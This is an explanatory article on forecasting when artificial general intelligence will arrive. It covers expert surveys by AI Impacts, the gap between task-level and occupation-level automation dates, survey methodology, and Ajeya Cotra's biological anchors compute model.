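# Forecasting when AGI will arrive: expert surveys, biological anchors and the spread of dates

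## What a forecast of AGI states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have predicted its arrival since the middle of the twentieth century, and in the last two decades they have done so more systematically, by polling one another, modeling the growth of computing power and extending trends. Their dates run from the late 2020s into the next century. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology, but some arises because forecasters define AGI differently, make different assumptions about what will happen in the world before it arrives, or report a single year out of a very wide range.

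### Timelines as probability distributions

In AGI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. For each future year, it gives the chance that AI will have reached the milestone by then. That chance can only rise with time, but it may never reach 100%, since a forecaster may think the milestone will never come. The median year is the year in which the chance passes 50%. Headlines usually report only the median, which leaves out much of the forecast.

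Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Boris, both give 2040 as their median year for AGI. Anna believes AGI requires many engineering advances, none of them mysterious, which will take a little over a decade. Boris believes present methods will either produce AGI in a few years or fail, and that if they fail, nobody can say how long the wait will be.

| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | Anna | Boris |
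|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2% | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 97% | 60% |
| 2100 | 99% | 75% |

Which forecast is right matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do in the next five years, and the median year doesn't help them. Ajeya Cotra built one of the best-known forecasts while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that her employer mainly wanted to know whether the chance of a transformative system within 10 to 20 years was at least in the tens of percent, because that would change what it funded. She also thought that opinion had split artificially between people expecting AGI any day and people expecting it in about 70 years. Given how little they knew, she thought they should have spread their probability over the years between.

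Real distributions tend to be skewed toward later dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, a member of that forecasting group, gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The last two dates are more than fifty years apart, compared with five years for the first two. This skew is expected because the milestone cannot arrive in the past, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. Uncertainty about a model's inputs widens the range further. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

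Pollsters have to reconstruct each person's probability curve from a few answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the matching years. They gave the other half three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the matching probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The year they report for a 50% chance is therefore where the average curve crosses 50%, which need not be the year the middle respondent would name.

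### The milestones

The least demanding milestone in common use concerns only software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts an automated coder as having arrived once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system could still lack what the group calls research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

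Definitions of AGI range from the ability of the median human to that of the top human experts. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The AI Futures Project requires AI to at least equal the top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. Better tools make people more capable, so a standard based on human performance could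 rise over time. The Forecasting Research Institute fixes human performance at its 2025 level, which prevents this.

Grace and colleagues ask about two milestones without using the word AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. Both exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They include physical work, which the AGI definitions above leave out, and this alone makes them harder to reach.

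Artificial superintelligence goes beyond all of these. Genewein and colleagues use the term only for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every domain.

Cotra's target, transformative AI, is instead defined by its effect on the world. It is AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, which Cotra made concrete as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she based the factor on the rise in growth from roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1% after it. The world economy now doubles in about 25 years. Under her definition it would double in two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year.

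A rough order from easiest to hardest is the automated coder, AGI at the level of the median person, AGI at the level of top professionals, HLMI and FAOL, and superintelligence. Several of these placements are open to dispute. Survey respondents have put HLMI and FAOL more than sixty years apart, even though the two look like nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

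Transformative AI is even harder to place in time relative to AGI. Cotra thought that a system somewhat less capable overall than a human could bring it about, in which case it would come before AGI. But Genewein and colleagues also take seriously the view that AGI will be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. If so, AGI could exist for a long time without anything meeting Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

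Robotics causes a similar difficulty. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, criticizes the AGI definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too lenient. The definition requires robotic skill, which lags behind other abilities, so AI might take over remote office work before meeting it. But it includes no test of long projects or original scientific insight, so AI might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Whether the definition is harder to meet than remote work is to automate depends on the order in which abilities arrive, which is part of what forecasters are trying to predict.

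### Conditions, feasibility and use

Many published dates are conditional on something else happening or not happening. Grace and colleagues told respondents who dated HLMI to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out a world war or a collapse of research funding. The FAOL questions lacked that instruction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team behind the AI Futures Model stated that its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it. Someone who expects such intervention could accept the team's whole analysis and still forecast a later date.

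The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures show how much a condition can change a forecast. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, in the sense that most of the expert panel will agree that it does. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The condition excludes every future in which AGI comes later or never. With those futures included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), somewhere in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough, since median answers to two separate questions do not strictly multiply, but it is enough to show that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast.

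Forecasts also differ on whether AI must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". By this standard, surgery is automatable once someone could build a machine that operates better and more cheaply than a surgeon, even if hospitals, regulators and patients keep human surgeons for another twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute requires slightly more. The system must be commercially available and its running cost must stay under a limit, but nobody has to buy it. Definitions of transformative AI require the most, because AI has to be in use to accelerate growth.

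Cotra estimated the year in which a developer could afford the computation to train a model that would transform the economy if people deployed copies of it everywhere, and used that year as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She acknowledged that the real date might be earlier, if a collection of specialized systems transformed the economy first, or later, if suitable data and training environments were lacking.

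### Computation

That proxy is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Developers train modern AI models rather than programming their abilities step by step. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives lay readers the example of a network that sees a million labeled photographs of cats and dogs and adjusts its internal wiring after each one, until it classifies new photographs correctly. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and larger models and harder tasks take more.

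The totals are so large that forecasters speak in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, by the figure in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. A computer performing 10¹⁵ operations every second would need 10⁸ seconds for that, or a little over three years. (The speed of a machine, in FLOP per second, and the total for a training run, in FLOP, are different quantities, and the literature often writes both as "FLOPs".)

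Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. If a model that needed 100 units of computation last year needs 50 this year, a developer with an unchanged budget is in the same position as one whose budget has doubled. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes this as a doubling of "effective compute", which is physical training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

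Genewein and colleagues work through an example with annual growth rates. Better hardware yields about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. Three years of such growth would multiply effective compute by a thousand, and ten years by ten billion.

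The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that algorithmic progress alone doubles language models' effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of about 6. Using 6 instead of 3 raises the combined factor to 22.5 a year, and after a decade the two projections differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

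It may be wrong to multiply the factors at all, because they may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, partly extrapolated, that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which present language models use, and a better division of computation between model size and training data. If that is right, algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in computation, and a slowdown in spending would reduce both factors.

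Effective compute also has the faults of whatever test defines "the same performance". The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that effective compute is meaningless without a measure of capability, and doubts that training computation as a single number still determines capability.

### From early predictions to present methods

The founders of computing and AI made predictions with few of these elements. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would often pass for a person in a five-minute typed conversation. Herbert Simon wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. More quantitative forecasts began with comparisons between computers and brains. The AI Futures Project recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, then moved his date to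 2040 in 1999. The inventor Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029 in 1999. Since 2001, Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance by 2028 rather than a single date. Cotra objected that this approach counted the cost of a computer as powerful as a brain but left out the cost of finding the program to run on it. Expert surveys came next, and Grace and colleagues list some from 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, before their own first one in 2016. Cotra's 2020 report, which used brain computation to estimate the cost of training, began a period of detailed quantitative models that continues with the AI Futures Model.

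Current forecasts use four kinds of method. Polling combines the probability judgments of AI researchers or of superforecasters (people selected for unusual accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). Compute models estimate how much training computation a milestone requires and when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, for example, uses a quantity of FLOP as a proxy for the milestone. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete or the revenue of AI companies, until it reaches a level that the forecaster equates with the milestone. Base-rate reasoning sets aside most details about AI and relies on how often comparable events, such as the success of other long-running research programs, have occurred in a given number of years.

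## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put nearly identical questions to AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The paper on the first survey was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Between the first survey and the latest, the date by which respondents as a group give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042. Both dates are calculated from hundreds or thousands of individual answers, and several steps in the calculation could reasonably have been done differently.

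### The four rounds

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who recently published at certain venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The first two rounds covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. For the third, in 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). About 15% of the people it contacted that year took the survey, a somewhat lower rate than in 2016.

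AI Impacts sent the fourth round to authors from the same six venues and published it only in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. The table's 2024 dates come from Portfolio, its sample sizes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its earlier dates from Grace and her co-authors' paper on the 2023 round.

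| Round | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Sources give different HLMI dates for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059, and Portfolio repeats that figure. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that they later changed their code slightly and cleaned the data better, which moved the date to 2060. The 2060 figure is the better one to compare with 2047 because it comes from the improved analysis.

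The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to about 37, mostly because six years had passed. The wait then dropped to 24 years in a little over one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both launched between the 2022 round, which ran from June to August, and the 2023 round, which ran in October. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two, which counts against the wider range of venues as an explanation for the drop. They also compared the two years' answers with a statistical test that limits the influence of extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found for HLMI would occur in about one in 10,000 samples.

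### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplies three points on a probability curve, either as years for set probabilities or as probabilities for set years, and the analysts fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a family of curves for waiting times, with one parameter for the shape (k) and one for the scale (θ). The relative likelihood that the wait lasts t years is proportional to

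t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

and the chance that the milestone has arrived by year t is the share of the area under this curve that lies to the left of t.

When k = 1 the formula becomes the exponential distribution, which is easier to work with. If m is the person's median wait, the chance of arrival within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

A researcher with a median of 20 years would then give a 10% chance by year 3 and a 90% chance by year 66. Answers of 3, 20 and 66 years therefore fit this curve almost exactly, but most people's answers won't, because a curve with two parameters cannot in general pass through three points. The gamma distribution also approaches 100% in the long run, so if a respondent thinks there is a real chance that HLMI will never come, the fitting procedure turns that belief into a very late date.

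The last step is to average the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities at each future date. Suppose there are only three respondents, with exponential curves whose medians are 5, 20 and 80 years.

| Years after the survey | Median 5 | Median 20 | Median 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 4% | 23% |
| 17 | 91% | 45% | 14% | 50% |
| 50 | over 99% | 82% | 35% | 72% |

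The averaged curve crosses 50% after about 17 years, the middle respondent's answer is 20 years, and the mean of the three medians is 35 years. Each number is a fair summary of the same opinions, and a newspaper could report any of them as "what experts expect".

Averaging the curves instead of the dates limits how far one person with an extreme view can move the 50% date. If the most skeptical respondent changed her median from 80 years to 800, the mean of the medians would jump from 35 to 275 years, but the averaged curve would still reach 50% after about 22. However, the averaged curve is much more spread out than a typical respondent's. In the original example, it reaches 10% in less than two years and 90% only after about 140, while the middle respondent puts those points at 3 and 66 years. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could therefore come from a minority of researchers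 with very short timelines, even if most respondents thought 2027 was out of the question.

Two summaries of the 2016 survey give different dates for a 50% chance of FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years, or 2116, while the averaged curve gives 2136. Part of the difference may come from respondents who gave probabilities instead of years, since their answers tend to imply later dates and a median of years leaves them out.

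Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to see how much such choices matter. Replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points made little difference to the group result. He also took the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date instead of the mean, which moves the 50% date in the example above from 17 years to 20. His largest change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast. A pooled date must fall between the two separate ones, which were 69 years apart in 2023, so it is much later than the HLMI date. Whether the answers should be pooled depends on what respondents thought they were being asked, which can't be settled statistically.

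### Asking for years or for probabilities

If researchers had a settled probability curve in mind, analysts would fit the same curve to their answers whichever half of the sample they were in. A researcher who answers 3, 20 and 66 years when asked when the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90% would answer about 29%, 50% and 82% if asked instead for the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Respondents implied later dates for HLMI when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. In 2023, those asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years, or 2057. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the two groups should not differ in what they know or believe about AI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate,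 so they give both equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

Respondents given fixed dates 10, 20 and 50 years away may take these as the range that the surveyors consider sensible and spread moderate probabilities across it. The surveys were not designed to test this explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

The 17-year difference between the two versions of the question is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date from 2022 to 2023. But AI Impacts used both versions in both years, so the difference in framing doesn't explain the fall. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. We can therefore say with some confidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but with much less confidence when they expected it at any one time.

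### The gap between tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is even larger and harder to explain. The two milestones look like nearly the same event, yet researchers gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving by a date 56 to 104 years later than the one they gave for HLMI, depending on the survey round. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so the gap doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

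The groups' forecasts were closer for the near future. Their 10% dates in 2023 were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. So they disagreed mostly about how long the process might take if it doesn't finish early.

Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap, but they list several possible causes. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot be the main cause. The HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which implies something like 30% by 2037. The FAOL group gave 10% by 2037. If the two milestones are the same event, disruption would have to prevent it in about two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise happen by 2037, and few people think that research is so likely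 to collapse within 14 years.

Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The most common answers were computer and mathematical occupations (91), the sciences (77) and health care (56). Many AI researchers apparently believe that work close to their own will be among the last to be automated.

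Concrete examples don't always push dates back, however. Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks. They gave installing the wiring in a new house 17 years, researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper 19 years, and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal 22 years. The longest estimate was 27 years, for solving a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. These estimates are much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. The wiring estimate is also evidence against the idea that the FAOL group gave later dates because only they were thinking of physical work, since 17 years is far short of 93.

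Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, gives this some indirect support by making the same mistake. It describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the question rules out. If specialists summarizing the survey can misread the question, busy respondents can too. A date near 2100 also makes more sense as a forecast of when the last human surgeon or judge will leave the job than of when someone could build a machine to do it.

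AI Impacts also used a third method to estimate when AI will reach human-level performance, one that relies on neither definition. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. If a researcher has worked for five years and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median estimate was 19 more years. This calculation ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first. On the other hand, it considers one area at a time, and machines won't match humans at everything until the slowest area reaches human level.

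On balance, the HLMI date looks like the better guide to what researchers think AI will be able to do, because their answers about specific tasks and their own fields agree with it. That agreement is evidence of consistency, not accuracy. The FAOL group were similar researchers surveyed in the same year, yet they gave a date about seven decades later in answer to a question that seemed to mean the same thing. Anyone who quotes 2042 as "the researchers' forecast" should also mention 2098.

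### Who answered

Because the response rate was 15% or 10%, critics ask whether the researchers who took part differ from those who did not. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many researchers are not very worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

AI Impacts replies that most people could not have known what they were declining. In its 2023 invitation, it described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It also paid respondents and sent many reminders, to give people without strong opinions a reason to take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit over particular questions. AI Impacts compares its response rate with those in an analysis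 of 199 surveys, where the median was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get about 10%.

The strongest check tests whether people with a special interest in the subject skewed the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given it little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This counters the charge that worried researchers inflated the risk figures. It is less useful for judging the dates, because people who rarely think about advanced AI could share the group's view of the danger and still expect advanced AI to arrive much later.

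The most useful evidence on whether non-response skewed the dates comes from 2023, when AI Impacts looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents and compared them with respondents. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. If half of all invitees had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of respondents, and correcting for the missing 8 percentage points would move the date by roughly a year. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only around a tenth of the population, so their lower response rate can't have changed the date much either.

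These checks make a large bias less likely but do not rule it out. They cover traits that AI Impacts could look up, such as gender and place of study, but not opinions about AI timelines. The fourth round also had a lower response rate than the third, so the checks made in 2023 may not apply to it.

According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers work with the most advanced systems, often before anyone outside those companies has seen them.

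Adding them would barely change the average, however. If such researchers made up an extra 5% of the sample and were all certain of HLMI before 2042, the group's estimated chance of HLMI by 2042 would rise only from 50% to 52.5%. The real dispute is whether their opinions should count for more than other people's. People who think inside knowledge is decisive will find a poll that gives each author one vote inadequate, while those who suspect that people at AI companies are too optimistic about their own products may prefer it.

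### Forecasts from people who are not forecasters

A further objection would apply even if every invitee had replied. Publishing at a conference shows that a person can do AI research. It does not show that she can predict where the field will be in 20 years, and still less that she can predict the funding, politics and economics on which its progress depends. Grace and colleagues concede this in their introduction, where they call the respondents experts in AI research and not in forecasting. AI Impacts adds that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Its defense is that governments and companies have to act on some view of the future anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision. (Other panels select their members partly for forecasting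 skill.)

The researchers also seem not to realize how far apart they are. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much", yet the individual curves ranged very widely. The narrow confidence band that Grace and colleagues draw around their 2023 result can be mistaken for agreement. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion, and with a large enough sample it would be narrow even if the respondents disagreed completely.

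Answers also shift in ways that are hard to connect with anything the respondents have learned. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the 50% date for FAOL moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164, while the date for HLMI moved one year earlier. In the 2023 survey, the FAOL date moved forward to 2116. Progress in AI might explain the 2023 change, but it can hardly explain the 28-year delay, since AI also advanced between 2016 and 2022.

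The task questions from 2022 and 2023 raise a related doubt. Between those surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Since 2016, the dates for 15 of the 18 comparable tasks have moved later, even as the HLMI date has moved earlier. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on their expectations about particular abilities, the two should have moved together. It seems more likely that the HLMI answers reflect a general impression of how fast the field is progressing, and that ChatGPT changed this impression more than it changed researchers' forecasts for specific tasks, such as when a robot will fold laundry.

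An impression of this kind can go out of date quickly, and the 2042 figure was already about 20 months old when it appeared. The respondents answered in December 2024. In July 2025 Grace wrote, in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results "should be out soon", but they came out more than a year later. The fall from 2060 to 2047 took less than 20 months, so the 2042 date is best read as a record of what AI researchers thought at the end of 2024. A survey taken today might well give a different date.

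## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

Survey respondents seem to have based their dates for HLMI on a general impression of how fast AI was improving. Ajeya Cotra wanted to base a forecast on something more measurable. She told Filan that people who extrapolate from how impressive AI looks cannot agree on what to count. Some say AI has automated only 0.1% of jobs, so the rest must be a thousand years away. Others say it has already solved vision, hearing and language, so only a couple of years' work remains.

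In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train a single transformative AI (TAI) model. The date depends on how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and on how fast the amount of computation that developers can afford will grow. She could extrapolate that growth from past trends. Nobody had trained such a model, however, so she had to estimate the computation it would take, and she turned to the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. Her biological anchors are six ways of using the brain, or the process that produced it, to estimate the computation needed for training.

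### From running a brain to training a model

Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly once a second. In his central estimate, Carlsmith counts each signal as one to ten FLOP. With 10¹⁴ synapses and ten FLOP per signal, the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

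Many people find this too simple and suspect that neurons do a lot of computation internally. Cotra told Filan that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this internal work would outweigh the synapses' work only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much as a synapse. Carlsmith considered many possible sources of hidden computation and found most of them implausible. The estimate is still uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and Cotra considered it the most important number to get right because all six anchors use it.

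A transformative model might need less computation than a brain, since it could lack some human abilities. But engineered products tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Eyes have a higher resolution than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do, but cost far more to manufacture. Starting from her estimate for the brain, Cotra took off one order of magnitude for the missing abilities and added about two for the inefficiency. The result was ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model means reading three or four words.

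Cotra also had to estimate the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In existing types of neural network, computation per parameter stays roughly constant as the network grows. She used this ratio to derive a figure of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has and a little fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

She could then estimate the cost of training with a formula:

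training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. The model needs to learn from K × P^α data points, where K and α come from how data requirements have grown with model size in existing systems. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.

Cotra's example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She supposed that it would have a brain larger than a bee's and smaller than a mouse's, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. She also supposed that it would take an hour of play (3,600 seconds) to tell whether the model was learning well. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, so the total is

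10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, this would have cost $200 million. Cotra was therefore not surprised that nobody had done it.

With the same K and α, a transformative model needs about 650 trillion data points, or about 20 million years of experience if each data point lasts one second. Training would take more than 30 million times as much compute if each lasted a year.

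### Effective horizon length

A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately, so its horizon is very short. A model that plays ten-minute games of StarCraft and gets feedback only from the final result has a horizon of ten minutes. Under natural selection, the horizon can be years, because an animal may live that long before it either reproduces or fails to. Cotra thought the horizon for a transformative model could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty. METR's time horizon is a different quantity, the length of the tasks that a finished model can complete.

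Cotra argued for a long horizon because a model that could replace workers across the economy or speed up science would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and existing training methods are far less efficient. AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that depends on language. The basic training algorithm had not become dramatically more efficient in decades, so Cotra doubted that researchers could design an efficient learner by hand. She thought they would more likely have to train a model to become one, as evolution did with animals. Evolution took a generation (months or years) to test whether one animal learned better than another, and each data point in training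 might have to last as long.

She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for steps that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. Developers can break a long chain of reasoning into short steps and train a model on those. A model may also succeed without mastering the long-term part of a task. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

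If training mixes short and long behaviors, the average horizon depends heavily on the proportions. Suppose a fixed share of the data teaches behaviors lasting one second, the same share of the remaining data teaches behaviors ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Cotra could not settle which mixture was realistic, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor.

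### The six anchors

The medians below are Cotra's, and the weights come from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
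| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra gives the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%. They depart least from current practice, since they assume a very large model of a familiar kind whose data requirements grow as they have in existing systems. She had also thought about these anchors the most.

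The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by a factor of 1,000, to 10²⁷, partly because existing models need far more experience than one human life provides and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge that evolution has built in. She raised the estimate again because it implied a substantial chance that existing training runs were already large enough. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a few hundred times that sum could buy a transformative model, some rich company would probably have bought one.

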